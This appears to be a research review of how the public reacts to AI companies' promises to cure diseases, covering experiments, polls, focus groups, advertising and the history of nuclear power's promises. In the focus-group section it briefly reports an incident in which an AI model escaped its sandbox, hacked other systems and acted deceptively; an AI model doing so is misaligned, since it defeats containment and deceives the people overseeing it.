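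The interviews and focus groups are more relevant to promises of cures. Some participants believed that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. According to the FrameWorks Institute, they seemed reassured when they read that AI finds patterns in data and has no consciousness. A developer who promises to end most diseases within a decade has to describe AI in almost the opposite way, as powerful enough to outdo generations of scientists. The promise could therefore revive the fear that AI will take over. Nobody has tested this, and the evidence that the plainer description reassures people comes from conversations with small groups.

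### The missing speaker

Brodeur and colleagues varied the source of the claims about AI and energy as well as their content. Some participants read that the claims came from scientists, and others that they came from a news article. Of the many outcomes, only people's preference for a fridge with AI over an ordinary one differed clearly by source. With so many outcomes, one such difference may well be due to chance.

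The speaker may still matter. The theory of persuasion knowledge predicts a difference when the speaker has an obvious motive, and neither of these speakers had one. The scientist and the journalist were both reporting on somebody else's product, and most readers had no reason to think that either would profit from being believed.

In a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26, researchers warned some participants that chatbots might be biased before they had a short conversation with ChatGPT. The strongest warning reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness by 28%. People who know that an executive is selling shares may similarly discount the executive's promise of cures, though a financial interest is a different problem from a chatbot's bias.

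Another way to strengthen a message is to say that many experts agree with it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments on such messages. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, which improved their beliefs about AI and made them more hopeful. Those changes increased support for AI research. The effect can weaken at each of these steps. In a climate experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a consensus message reduced misperceptions of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened people's own beliefs about climate change by at most about 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly change their support for public action.

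Companies that promise cures within a decade can't easily use this method. The doctors and drug developers who responded to Amodei's video mostly disagreed with him, so an honest message about expert opinion would probably have to include their objections.

Two newer experiments come close to the missing comparison, but neither would show whether Amodei's promise makes people trust Anthropic more or less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people prefer AI regulations developed by governments to those developed by private firms, so it varies who writes a rule rather than who makes a promise. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, varies videos and information about AI, but its main outcomes are economic expectations and policy views.

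Experiments that use executives' real quotations can show how people react to those statements from those executives. To measure how much of the reaction is due to the speaker, researchers would also need to attribute the same statements to someone else.

### When people hear both sides

Outside a laboratory, people who hear promises of cures also hear replies from doctors, rivals and comedians. Experiments with competing messages suggest that these replies affect people's views, but the results differ on which side is more persuasive.

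When Bingaman and colleagues gave people both the hopeful and the frightening sentence, support for AI averaged 2.55. That is between the averages for each sentence alone and not clearly different from either. Each sentence alone had so little effect that the other had almost nothing to offset.

A much larger experiment found that a mixed message worked more like a warning. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read an imaginary politician's statement that AI and automation would create jobs and raise productivity. Others read that these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and a third group read a balanced statement with both the hopes and the fears. A control group read no statement.

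The optimistic statement lowered the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0, so adding the optimistic message cancelled less than half of the pessimistic one's effect. But people who read the balanced statement had taken in both sides. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned job losses more often than the control group did and also made more arguments in favour of the market.

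This is a warning for companies that promise cures and discuss catastrophic risks in the same letter. Doing both may well make them seem more honest, but it may also strengthen readers' wish for government action, which a company that sincerely wants regulation would presumably welcome. The comparison is imperfect because the statements were about jobs and promised government policies to match, and many people would weigh a cure for cancer differently from a rise in productivity.

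Battiston and colleagues also found that people who started out hopeful about these technologies responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out gloomy responded more to the optimistic one. One would expect the opposite if people simply used messages to confirm what they already think. This gives some hope that a believable promise could reach sceptics, although the study did not test whether people would believe one from a company.

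### Why the effects may not carry over

Participants in these experiments have to read the message. FrameWorks kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and the researchers in the May 2024 experiment removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. Most people who come across a promise of cures online probably give it a few seconds, if they notice it at all. For this reason alone, effects outside the experiments should be smaller.

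Removing impatient readers can also distort the comparison. In the May 2024 experiment, 1,330 people remained in the control group, but only 829 and 877 remained in the two groups that read articles. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of the people assigned an article dropped out or failed a check. The control group had no article to skip, so it probably kept more of its impatient members. People who patiently read 400 words about AI may differ from impatient people in other ways, including how they feel about AI.

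People who are paid to answer questions often answer carelessly. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed it before analysing the data. This was sensible, but it probably left more careless answers in the data, and these tend to hide real effects.

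Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the effects. Brodeur and colleagues asked readers to rate, from -100 to 100, what impact the text said AI would have on the environment, and to give their own opinions on the same scale. If the question about the text came first, it may have pulled readers' opinions towards the text. People may also guess what the researchers hope to find and, out of politeness, give answers that support it.

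The timing of the questions is probably a bigger problem. The American, German and three-country experiments all measured people's opinions in the same session as the message, and none followed up weeks later to see whether the effects had faded. People may also forget who made a promise but remember the promise itself, in which case a distrusted speaker might be more persuasive a month later than immediately after the message.

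Seeing a single message in an experiment also differs from hearing the same promise for years. Repetition might strengthen a promise by making it familiar, or weaken it by turning it into the cliché that Amodei described. All the earlier promises together could therefore have had a large effect even if a single message has a small one.

Survey answers predict behavior poorly. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose a petition about AI and then sent them to a real petition website. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. If promises of cures raised trust by a few points on a questionnaire, the effect on votes, purchases or protests could be much smaller.

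### An experiment that could answer the question

In the missing experiment, all participants would read the same neutral description of an AI company. The control group would read only that. Everyone else would also read a short promise that AI will cure major diseases, in one of 16 versions that combine the following choices.

| What varies | The two versions | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
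| Speaker | The company's chief executive, or an independent cancer researcher | Whether people react to the speaker's motive |
| Date | "Within ten years", or no date | Whether a deadline makes the promise more impressive or less credible |
| Risks | The speaker admits that AI could do serious harm, or doesn't mention risks | Whether candour raises trust in the company |
| Reply | A doctor explains why trials take years, or nobody replies | Whether the promise survives an expert's objection |

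These experiments need a control group that sees no promise. Without one, researchers could learn that people prefer a scientist's promise to an executive's, but not whether the executive's promise lowers trust.

The speaker is the hardest part of the experiment to set up honestly. Researchers shouldn't attribute an executive's words to a real scientist who never said them. They could look for a scientist and an executive who have made nearly the same claim, or describe the speakers only by their jobs and tell participants afterwards that the speakers were invented. Brodeur and colleagues solved this neatly for their scientists and journalists by linking the same claims to a scientific study and to a news article about it.

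The questions should cover the company's ability, benevolence and integrity separately. *From tools to thieves* (2025) offers a starting point, with questions about whether AI's output will be accurate, whether AI will be good for most people, and whether it will be safe to use. These would need rewriting to ask about the company instead of AI, because a dishonest company can sell a safe product. A better question about integrity would be whether the company keeps its word. The study combined its three questions into one index of trust, but doing that here could hide opposite effects on perceived ability and integrity.

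Researchers should also ask about risks unrelated to medicine to test the affect heuristic. They could test whether trust leads to acceptance by asking participants how much freedom the company should have and offering them a real petition to sign.

Such an experiment would need at least three interviews. Researchers would first measure trust about a week before the message, so that the questions don't give away the purpose of the study. They would measure it again right after the message and a third time about four weeks later. The invitation to the last interview shouldn't mention cures, because that would remind people of the promise when the researchers want to measure how much its effect has faded.

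How many people this takes depends on how small an effect is worth finding. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is a reasonable target. If half the population starts out above a certain level of trust, an effect that size would raise the share to about 54%. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With d = 0.10, each group needs about 1,570 people. Brodeur and colleagues aimed for at least 394 people per group because they wanted to detect an effect of 0.20. Halving the effect makes the necessary sample four times as large.

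A total of 3,140 readers, about 196 for each of the 16 versions, is enough for all four comparisons because each comparison uses every reader. To test the effect of the speaker, researchers can compare the 1,570 people who read the executive's promise with the 1,570 who read the scientist's, whatever else the text contained. They can then split the same readers by date, by risks and by reply. A control group of another 1,570 people would allow a comparison with everyone who read the executive's promise. This brings the number needed at the final interview to 4,710. If a quarter of participants drop out before then, the researchers need to recruit 6,280.

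This sample would be too small for some of the most interesting questions. To test whether admitting risks helps an executive more than it helps a scientist, researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. With 3,140 readers, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.20 standard deviations or more, and detecting a gap of 0.10 would require 12,560. It would also be hard to study people who already trust AI companies. If they make up 15% of the sample, as in Anthropic's survey, about 235 would hear from the executive and another 235 would be in the control group, enough to detect effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more.

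The study would be useful even if it found no effect. With 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.07 standard deviations, so a result close to zero would rule out all but a tiny average effect of hearing the promise once, at least for people like the participants.

An AI company that makes these promises could afford to fund the study. Battiston and colleagues surveyed nearly twice as many people as the basic version needs, and Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000. It would be wise for the company to let independent researchers design the study and publish the results, whatever they are. With a larger budget, the researchers could also send some participants a new promise every week for several months to find out whether repetition makes people believe the promises or tire of them.

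## How people react to the executives' own words and advertisements

Experiments with invented texts leave out the people who make the promises. A few organisations have tested the industry's real messages, including some executives' own sentences. Most of them were promoting a policy or selling a service, and hardly any asked about trust in a particular company.

### Quotations without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that works on marriage and family life. Some respondents were part of a national sample, and the rest came from six states. All respondents read real quotations about AI in random order, without the speakers' names.

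Three quotations favoured AI. One was by Sam Altman, and the others were by David Sacks, an AI investor who advised the White House on the subject, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI.

| What the speaker said | Agree | Disagree | Everyone else | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: faster science and higher productivity from AI will greatly improve life | 38% | 18% | 44% | +20 |
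| Sacks: the US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% | 21% | 44% | +14 |
| Andreessen: AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% | 37% | +1 |

Altman's statement did best of the three, but it is much milder than a promise to cure disease because it doesn't mention a specific illness or date.

Some of the voters who agreed with Altman are uneasy about AI. While 29% of voters called AI intriguing or exciting, 71% called it concerning or a big threat. Even if everyone in the hopeful group agreed with him, at least 9% of voters must have agreed despite their worries.

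Two statements more critical of AI did better than Altman's. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" drew 60% agreement, but few people would oppose the justice and reverence for life it invokes, and many AI executives would endorse it too. Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" is a fairer comparison. It drew 44% agreement and a higher net score than Altman's, so fewer than 24% can have disagreed.

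Toscano and Stone conclude that voters would rather hear about AI serving science than hear sweeping praise of it. That is plausible, but they tested only one quotation of each kind. The praise came from Andreessen, who also told people not to fear AI and that they owed its development to their children. Voters may have disliked being told this more than they disliked the praise.

The institute, which chose the quotations, opposes federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI and had already run three polls on that question. Its bias would tend to make the pro-AI statements look bad, so that bias can't easily explain why Altman's did fairly well.

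Hiding the names stopped people from simply responding to whether they liked the speaker. That makes it a good test of the message, but it also removes the main reason to suspect the message, which is that the speaker profits if people believe it. People can also agree with a statement without trusting the person who made it.

### When people know who is talking

Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, asked 2,716 Americans how much they trust leaders in government and the technology industry who say AI's productivity will benefit everyone. The poll, published in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), asked about these leaders only as a group. It found 36% trust and 56% distrust, a net score of -20.

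That score of -20 is 40 points below Altman's +20, though he had also promised productivity. The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to the speaker, because Altman didn't say that everyone would benefit, the poll included politicians as well as technology leaders, and it asked about trust instead of agreement. The content clearly matters too, since the same leaders' net score falls to -41 when they say that AI won't cause widespread job losses.

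*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of asking leading questions and offering false choices. The criticism is fair for some of the material, such as a campaign video claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The two questions about leaders are worded more plainly, though asking whether people trust "leaders" may itself invite suspicion.

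Many people may not distinguish one AI company's promise from another's. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. Most had little to say about particular companies because they didn't know enough about them. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy and whether the companies put profit first.

Members of both parties praised Anthropic for refusing to help the government with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One 79-year-old woman said the company's ethics made her more interested in using Claude. These people were responding to the refusal, which is much better evidence of integrity than a forecast about medicine.

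### Claims of miracles in focus groups

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which parts of a message they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. One script made a techno-optimist case for AI. Participants did not believe many of its "miraculous claims" about exponential improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They also did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

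These focus groups are the closest published test of Amodei's prediction about "relics of the past", but the evidence is weak. Focus groups are small, and the summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. The project was looking for messages in favour of safety rules, and Engagious labels the techno-optimist script the "opposition" script, so it may be less persuasive than one written by techno-optimists. The word "many" also means that participants may have believed some of the claims.

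The first pro-safety script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Among participants, liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Risks they had seen as conjecture now seemed real.

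The researchers changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Still, it apparently persuaded people when three famous names had not. A real cure might likewise persuade people better than another forecast, though nobody has tested that.

### Campaign messages with a medical line

The best-designed campaign test comes from Britain. Teneo, a consultancy that sells advice on persuasion, published it as *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). A polling firm randomly assigned 2,004 adults to read one of five arguments for AI or no argument. One argument was that AI would improve public services, mostly through quicker diagnosis, better-managed waiting lists and less paperwork, and could speed up new treatments, "including for cancer and dementia".

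Among people who read this text, 56% supported increasing the use of AI, compared with 45% of those who read nothing. With about 330 people per group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 7.6 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. Support was 52% among people who read a text about making everyday life easier. The four-point difference between the two texts could easily be due to chance, though Teneo calls the first text's argument the only one that changed minds.

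The sentence about cancer may have contributed little to the effect. When the 186 people who liked the public-services text explained why, 27% mentioned shorter waits in the National Health Service and 13% mentioned medical research. The text gave research much less space, which explains some of the difference. Shorter waits may also have appealed more because patients might notice them next year.

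The text's claims were modest, and 64% of its readers found them believable, compared with only 43% for a text claiming that AI could make everyone better off. But believability was not enough to win support. Of the people who read a text about developing AI safely, 63% found it believable, but support was 45%, the same as without any message.

British politicians seem to like a similar argument. When 102 members of Parliament were given six arguments about AI's benefits to society, 64% thought the one about faster diagnosis and new treatments for cancer and dementia would most persuade their colleagues. Only a quarter of the 502 technology professionals in the study guessed this.

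In the United States, the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours innovation, tested whether cures would persuade people to make things easier for AI companies. For Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025), a polling firm asked 1,170 likely voters whether companies should find it easier or harder to develop AI for four purposes:

| Purpose of the AI | Easier | More difficult |
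|---|---|---|
| Finding cures for rare diseases | 50% | 10% |
| Disaster prediction, air safety and government efficiency | 48% | 11% |
| Cheaper groceries, utilities and petrol | 45% | 9% |
| National security | 34% | 17% |

Cures ranked first, but their two-point lead over disaster prediction and air safety is too small to mean much. Among the same voters, 57% wanted more regulation of AI and only 7% wanted less. When asked whom they trusted most to develop AI, 38% chose scientists and researchers and 23% chose technology corporations. So at least some voters must have wanted both to help companies look for cures and to regulate them more in general.

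The Cicero Institute's *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* (2025) makes the survey result sound more favourable by saying that 70% want regulations on AI for rare-disease cures "eased or kept the same". That figure combines the 50% who chose "easier" with the 20% who wanted no change, and the question didn't mention regulations.

In another poll, Rasmussen Reports and the free-market Heartland Institute asked likely voters whether they would let AI systems see their health records, financial data and other personal data for a better chance of curing diseases and solving other social and economic problems. Fifty-one percent said they would, and 35% were opposed. The pollsters didn't ask a version of the question without cures, so the results can't show how much of the support depended on them.

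Not all industry campaigners rely on medicine to promote AI. *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*, from the technology trade group TechNet, announced an advertising campaign and mentioned vaccines and earlier detection of cancer, but mainly as things AI was already helping with. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political fundraising group with close ties to OpenAI, was promoting AI's economic benefits to voters in 2026. Neither source reports tests of which approach works better.

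### What the companies advertised instead

In their advertisements during the February 2026 Super Bowl, the best-known AI companies promised much smaller things than cures. Google showed a mother using AI to help her son imagine their new home. OpenAI told viewers that "You Can Just Build Things". Fortune describes how Anthropic mocked the idea of chatbots that carry advertisements and promised to keep Claude free of them. Amazon made fun of the fear of AI by showing the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining that its assistant Alexa was trying to kill him.

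Viewers were not very impressed by the Super Bowl ads about AI. System1's *Did AI Kill the Super Bowl Star?* (2026) gives them an average of 2.1 stars on a scale from 1 to 5.9, compared with 2.7 for all ads in the game. The average American ad gets 2.4, according to MediaPost's *2 Super Bowl Ads From NFL Tops In Creative Effectiveness*. Google's ad scored 3.3. According to System1, ads scored low when they listed product features instead of telling a human story.

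The public ratings collected by USA Today also varied a lot by company. More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest* (2026) lists 54 ads, with Amazon's tied for 10th place, Google's tied for 23rd, OpenAI's 45th and Anthropic's tied for 46th. Experts rated Anthropic's ad higher than the public did. Kellogg School's *The Kellogg Bowl* (2026) reports that a business-school panel ranked Google's ad first and also gave Anthropic's top marks.

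Anthropic's poor rating doesn't show that viewers disbelieved its promise, because they were rating the advertisement. The joke also made little sense to people who didn't know that OpenAI planned to put ads in ChatGPT, a problem that the data firm PeakMetrics raised in Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl*. In theory, the promise should do more for trust than a prediction about cancer, because it concerns Anthropic's own conduct, it costs the company revenue, and anyone can check it.

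Marketing Brew cites one social media analysis in which nearly half the mentions of AI ads were negative, and another in which only about 3.5% of mentions of the ChatGPT and Claude brands were negative. AI ads made up only 6% of the conversation about Super Bowl advertising, so most people who disliked them probably didn't dwell on it.

Viewers' reactions to OpenAI's other advertisements give a slightly better idea of what people want to hear. iSpot (2026) tested twelve ChatGPT ads on at least 500 viewers each. Ten scored below the norm for AI software, and only one scored above it. That ad showed a family using ChatGPT on its farm, and one viewer liked "how it applies to everyday people". Others complained that the daughter asked about saving water even though data centres use so much of it.

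But big themes don't necessarily put people off. An ad titled "The Intelligence Age" made 49% of viewers more likely to buy or visit, above the norm of 41%. The less successful ads may have failed mainly because they made viewers read small scrolling text.

### Liking the goal and doubting the miracle

Altman's net score of +20 is consistent with the disbelief in the focus groups because Amodei makes a stronger claim. A person can expect AI to speed up science and produce better drugs, and still think it absurd that AI will end cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness within a decade.

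Each extra disease on the list also adds a reason for doubt. If a listener gives each of the four diseases a 70% chance of disappearing in time, and those chances are independent, the chance that all four disappear is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The chances are not really independent, because the same advances in AI could help with several diseases. But the chance for the whole list can never be higher than the chance for its least likely item, which for many Americans is probably mental illness.

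The methods could explain some of the contrast. Voters in the quotation test read a few sentences and ticked an answer, and some may have agreed only because they liked the idea of progress. The focus groups heard a longer script and discussed it together, and one confident sceptic can sway a group.

None of these tests measured whether people who disbelieved a promise also thought less of whoever made it, so they can't show whether most people find the cancer promise "deceptive", as Amodei believes.

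## Nuclear power: great promises and public opinion

The history of nuclear power can give some idea of what happens to trust when a grand promise has had decades to come true, which polls and experiments about AI can't yet show. In the 1940s and 1950s, American officials promised that atomic energy would help defeat disease and make electricity almost free. Pollsters have since followed public opinion through three famous accidents and a recovery in support.

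### Free electricity and longer lives

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations, Eisenhower (1953) tried to change the world's view of the atom as mainly a weapon. He proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for agriculture, medicine and other peaceful purposes. He pledged American help so that man's inventiveness "shall not be dedicated to his death, but consecrated to his life".

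The best-known promise came the following year from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of both nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear research. He told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", which became a catchphrase. Hardly anyone remembers that he also expected great famines to become a thing of the past and people to live far longer, "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the regulator's historian, quotes the whole passage.

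Strauss's speech was about fission throughout, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers every commercial reactor. Defenders of the industry have argued that he was thinking of fusion, which joins light atoms. The fusion programme was still secret in 1954, so he couldn't have named it, but the historian found nothing in his papers to support this theory. A few days after the speech, when reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, Strauss said that electricity too cheap to meter might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he stressed that it was a very long-range prospect.

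Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. One utility's president called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. James Ramey, a former member of the Commission, later said nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. That may be true of people in the industry, but a *New York Times* science reporter featured the phrase in articles and a book, so the newspaper's readers had less reason to doubt it.

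Strauss had told his audience that he was making predictions as a private person, not for the government, but that distinction was soon lost. In 2003 the chairman of the industry's main association was still complaining that the quotation had "plagued" nuclear power since its early days.

### Isotopes against cancer

The closest parallel to a promise to cure disease is the Atomic Energy Commission's publicity about cancer. The Commission's reactors could produce radioactive isotopes, unstable forms of elements such as iodine and cobalt. Doctors can use the isotopes' radiation to attack a tumour, and researchers can use them as tracers to follow a substance through the body.

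The isotope programme began as a public show. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009) describes dozens of newspapermen crowding around a stage in front of the reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the first shipment in August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in its *Fourth Semiannual Report* (1948) that isotopes were atomic energy's first great contribution to peacetime welfare, since industrial power might be a decade or more away. It wrote that isotopes would "speed the battle against disease", and was already giving away three kinds for cancer research.

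In early 1949 the Commission made its entire range of isotopes free to cancer researchers and set aside $450,000 for the first year, according to *Campaign Against Cancer*, a newspaper report of the time. Another newspaper covered the Commission's research on the "detection and cure of cancer" under the headline *Isotopes Aid In Cancer War*. By 1955 the Commission had sent scientists and doctors nearly 64,000 shipments of radioactive material, according to Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013). The Commission also published booklets for the public, including Phelan's *Radioisotopes in Medicine*, with a foreword about the "myriad benefits" of nuclear energy.

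The Commission was more careful than the headlines. In its 1948 report, it gave no date for a cure and warned that tracers were not usually a shortcut to results. Pioneering laboratories had filled notebooks with useless data. The most specific forecast in the 1949 newspaper report was that cobalt-60 would become an effective substitute for radium, which was rare and expensive. This was correct, and hospitals around the world treated cancer patients with cobalt machines for decades.

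Medicine was also politically useful. As Creager explains, people saw biology and medicine as civilian by nature, but associated physics with weapons. The Commission therefore gave priority to medical and biological work when it began exporting isotopes, which were a by-product of the weapons programme.

No pollster seems to have asked whether the free isotopes made people trust the Commission more. Any goodwill the isotopes created had limits. According to a *Physics Today* review of Creager's book, people first hailed isotopes for "everything from curing cancer to improving foreign relations", but came to see them as a potential poison as their view of radioactivity changed.

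### What the polls recorded

For two decades after Strauss's speech, most Americans who had an opinion supported nuclear power. The polling firm Harris regularly asked Americans whether they were for or against "the building of more nuclear power plants". In the mid-1970s, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Another pollster, cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, found a smaller lead in 1976, with 48% for more plants and 31% against.

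By October 1978 the ratio in the Harris poll had fallen to two to one. For the first time, Harris also found a strong majority against having a plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%.

Five months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did not appear to harm anyone's health, but supporters' lead in the Harris poll fell from 26 points to 1. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared for a while when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. In January 1980 it was 12 points.

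The much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 had a more lasting effect. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap assembled three decades of American polls in a 1994 article. Rosa later summarized the longest series in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. A large majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public was ambivalent after it, and a large majority opposed nuclear power after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it.

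But many people who didn't want new plants were happy to keep the old ones. When Gallup asked about the *use* of nuclear energy to provide electricity in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, 57% were in favour. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts the peak at 62% in 2010. Support was 57% both just before the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 and a year later.

2016 was the only year in Gallup's series when a majority opposed nuclear energy, and no new accident explained it. Common Dreams (2016) reported that support fell from 51% to 44% in a year, and from 68% to 53% among Republicans. Overall support recovered to 61% by 2025.

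Support has also recovered on other survey questions. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that 59% of Americans favoured more plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020. In March 2026, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001 (Gallup 2026, full results).

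The most favourable figure comes from Bisconti Research (2026), a consultancy that specialises in opinion on nuclear energy. It found 77% in favour and 23% opposed, with nobody undecided.

| Year | Subject of the question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Building more plants (HuffPost) | 48% | 31% |
| 1994 | Using nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 57% | 37% |
| 1999 | Building more plants (Rosa) | 26% | 60% |
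| 2016 | Using nuclear energy for electricity (Common Dreams) | 44% | 54% |
| 2025 | Using nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 61% | 35% |
| 2026 | A plant in the respondent's area (Gallup) | 45% | 53% |
| 2026 | Nuclear energy in general (Bisconti Research) | 77% | 23% |

Only the same question, asked repeatedly, gives good evidence that opinion has changed. Comparing two rows from different questions can make support appear to fall or rise sharply. Soon after the Three Mile Island accident, pollsters could shift opposition by 40 percentage points by changing how strongly a question assured people of safety, according to Resources.

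### Why support fell and came back

The accident at Three Mile Island clearly hurt support for nuclear power, but it can't explain the local opposition that Harris had found five months earlier. That opposition hardly changed after the accident. Not many people decided that reactors were more dangerous, either. In October 1978, 64% considered them at least somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the accident.

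The accident was much worse for the reputation of the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison. Its representatives made reassuring statements that they later had to take back, and one said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown. Majorities in the polls consistently accused the company of concealing the danger. *Nuclear reactions*, an article on the surveys of the period, describes public trust in the industry as being at an all-time low. This fits Slovic's argument that definite bad events do the most damage to trust, but people were also reacting to the company's apparent dishonesty.

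Distrust of the government is a weaker explanation for the reaction in 1979. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It had a similar conflict in medicine, where it supplied isotopes and regulated their use in patients. The grant database Grantome has a summary of Creager's research that raises the possibility that the Commission's enthusiasm for civilian benefits made it worse at protecting patients and experimental subjects. But Congress had voted in 1974 to split the Commission. After the accident, 44% of Americans rated the new regulator's performance positively and 41% negatively, a much better result than Metropolitan Edison's.

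The atomic bomb probably made people more afraid of reactors. A power reactor can't explode like one, but 36% of respondents to a *New York Times* poll thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. The historian Spencer Weart traces nuclear fear to images of radioactivity that were popular decades before Hiroshima. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people were more supportive when they saw only the calculated risks and didn't know they were for nuclear power. Part of the opposition seems to come from what the word "nuclear" brings to mind.

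News coverage made these fears more prominent. In a 1989 study, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined competing storylines in media coverage of nuclear power, including an early one about technological progress. After Three Mile Island, stories about runaway technology and the need to hold companies accountable dominated, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, and reporters often compared the two. It is hard to tell how much the coverage changed opinion, because reporters and the public were reacting to the same events.

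The cost of nuclear power explains the industry's decline better than it explains public opinion. General Electric announced in the 1960s that it would build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $91 million without a federal subsidy. SourceWatch's *Spinning the Bomb*, a critical account of the industry's publicity, says the company accepted a loss on the deal. Rosa points out that no one had ordered a US reactor since 1978, so utilities had stopped buying them before the accident at Three Mile Island.

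Energy prices may explain some of the later changes in opinion. Gallup notes that petrol was relatively cheap in 2016, when most Americans opposed nuclear energy, and that inflation since 2021 may have contributed to the recovery in support. Concern about the climate is another likely reason. When Pew Research Center asked supporters in 2025 to explain their view in their own words, 40% mentioned clean or low-carbon energy.

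### Did the broken promise matter?

Strauss's prediction that electricity would become too cheap to meter never came true. Nuclear power still cost more than conventional power in 1962, so attentive people could already see that the prediction was doubtful. But supporters still outnumbered opponents by three to one more than a decade later. Support then fell and eventually recovered while the promise stayed broken, so the broken promise can't explain these changes by itself.

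The unmet promise of cheap electricity may have made people less forgiving when something else went wrong. Those who felt misled might have been quicker to believe that Metropolitan Edison was hiding something. Rosa lists past accidents, growing mistrust of institutions and the industry's misrepresentations among the causes of public unease, but we can't tell from the polls how much each contributed.

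Campaigners also seem to have used the industry's promises against it. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on anti-nuclear rhetoric, identifies four main themes, including "Mirage" and "Mirage Two". But opponents today rarely give the promises as a reason. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 44% of opponents mentioned safety, 14% the environment in general and 14% toxic waste.

The misrepresentations that Rosa lists include the promise that plants would operate safely, as well as the promise of cheap electricity. A serious accident publicly breaks the promise of safety on a particular day, while no single event marks the failure to deliver cheap electricity. Accidents and broken promises therefore partly overlap as explanations. The American record suggests that people forgave or forgot a benefit that never arrived more easily than they forgave a danger they had been told not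 to worry about.

### Why France kept building

After the oil crisis of 1973, France built dozens of reactors to reduce its dependence on imported oil, and they came to supply most of its electricity. French campaigners failed to stop construction, even though public support for nuclear power was at similar levels in France, Germany and the United States. France's reactor programme therefore doesn't show that the French trusted nuclear power more than Americans did.

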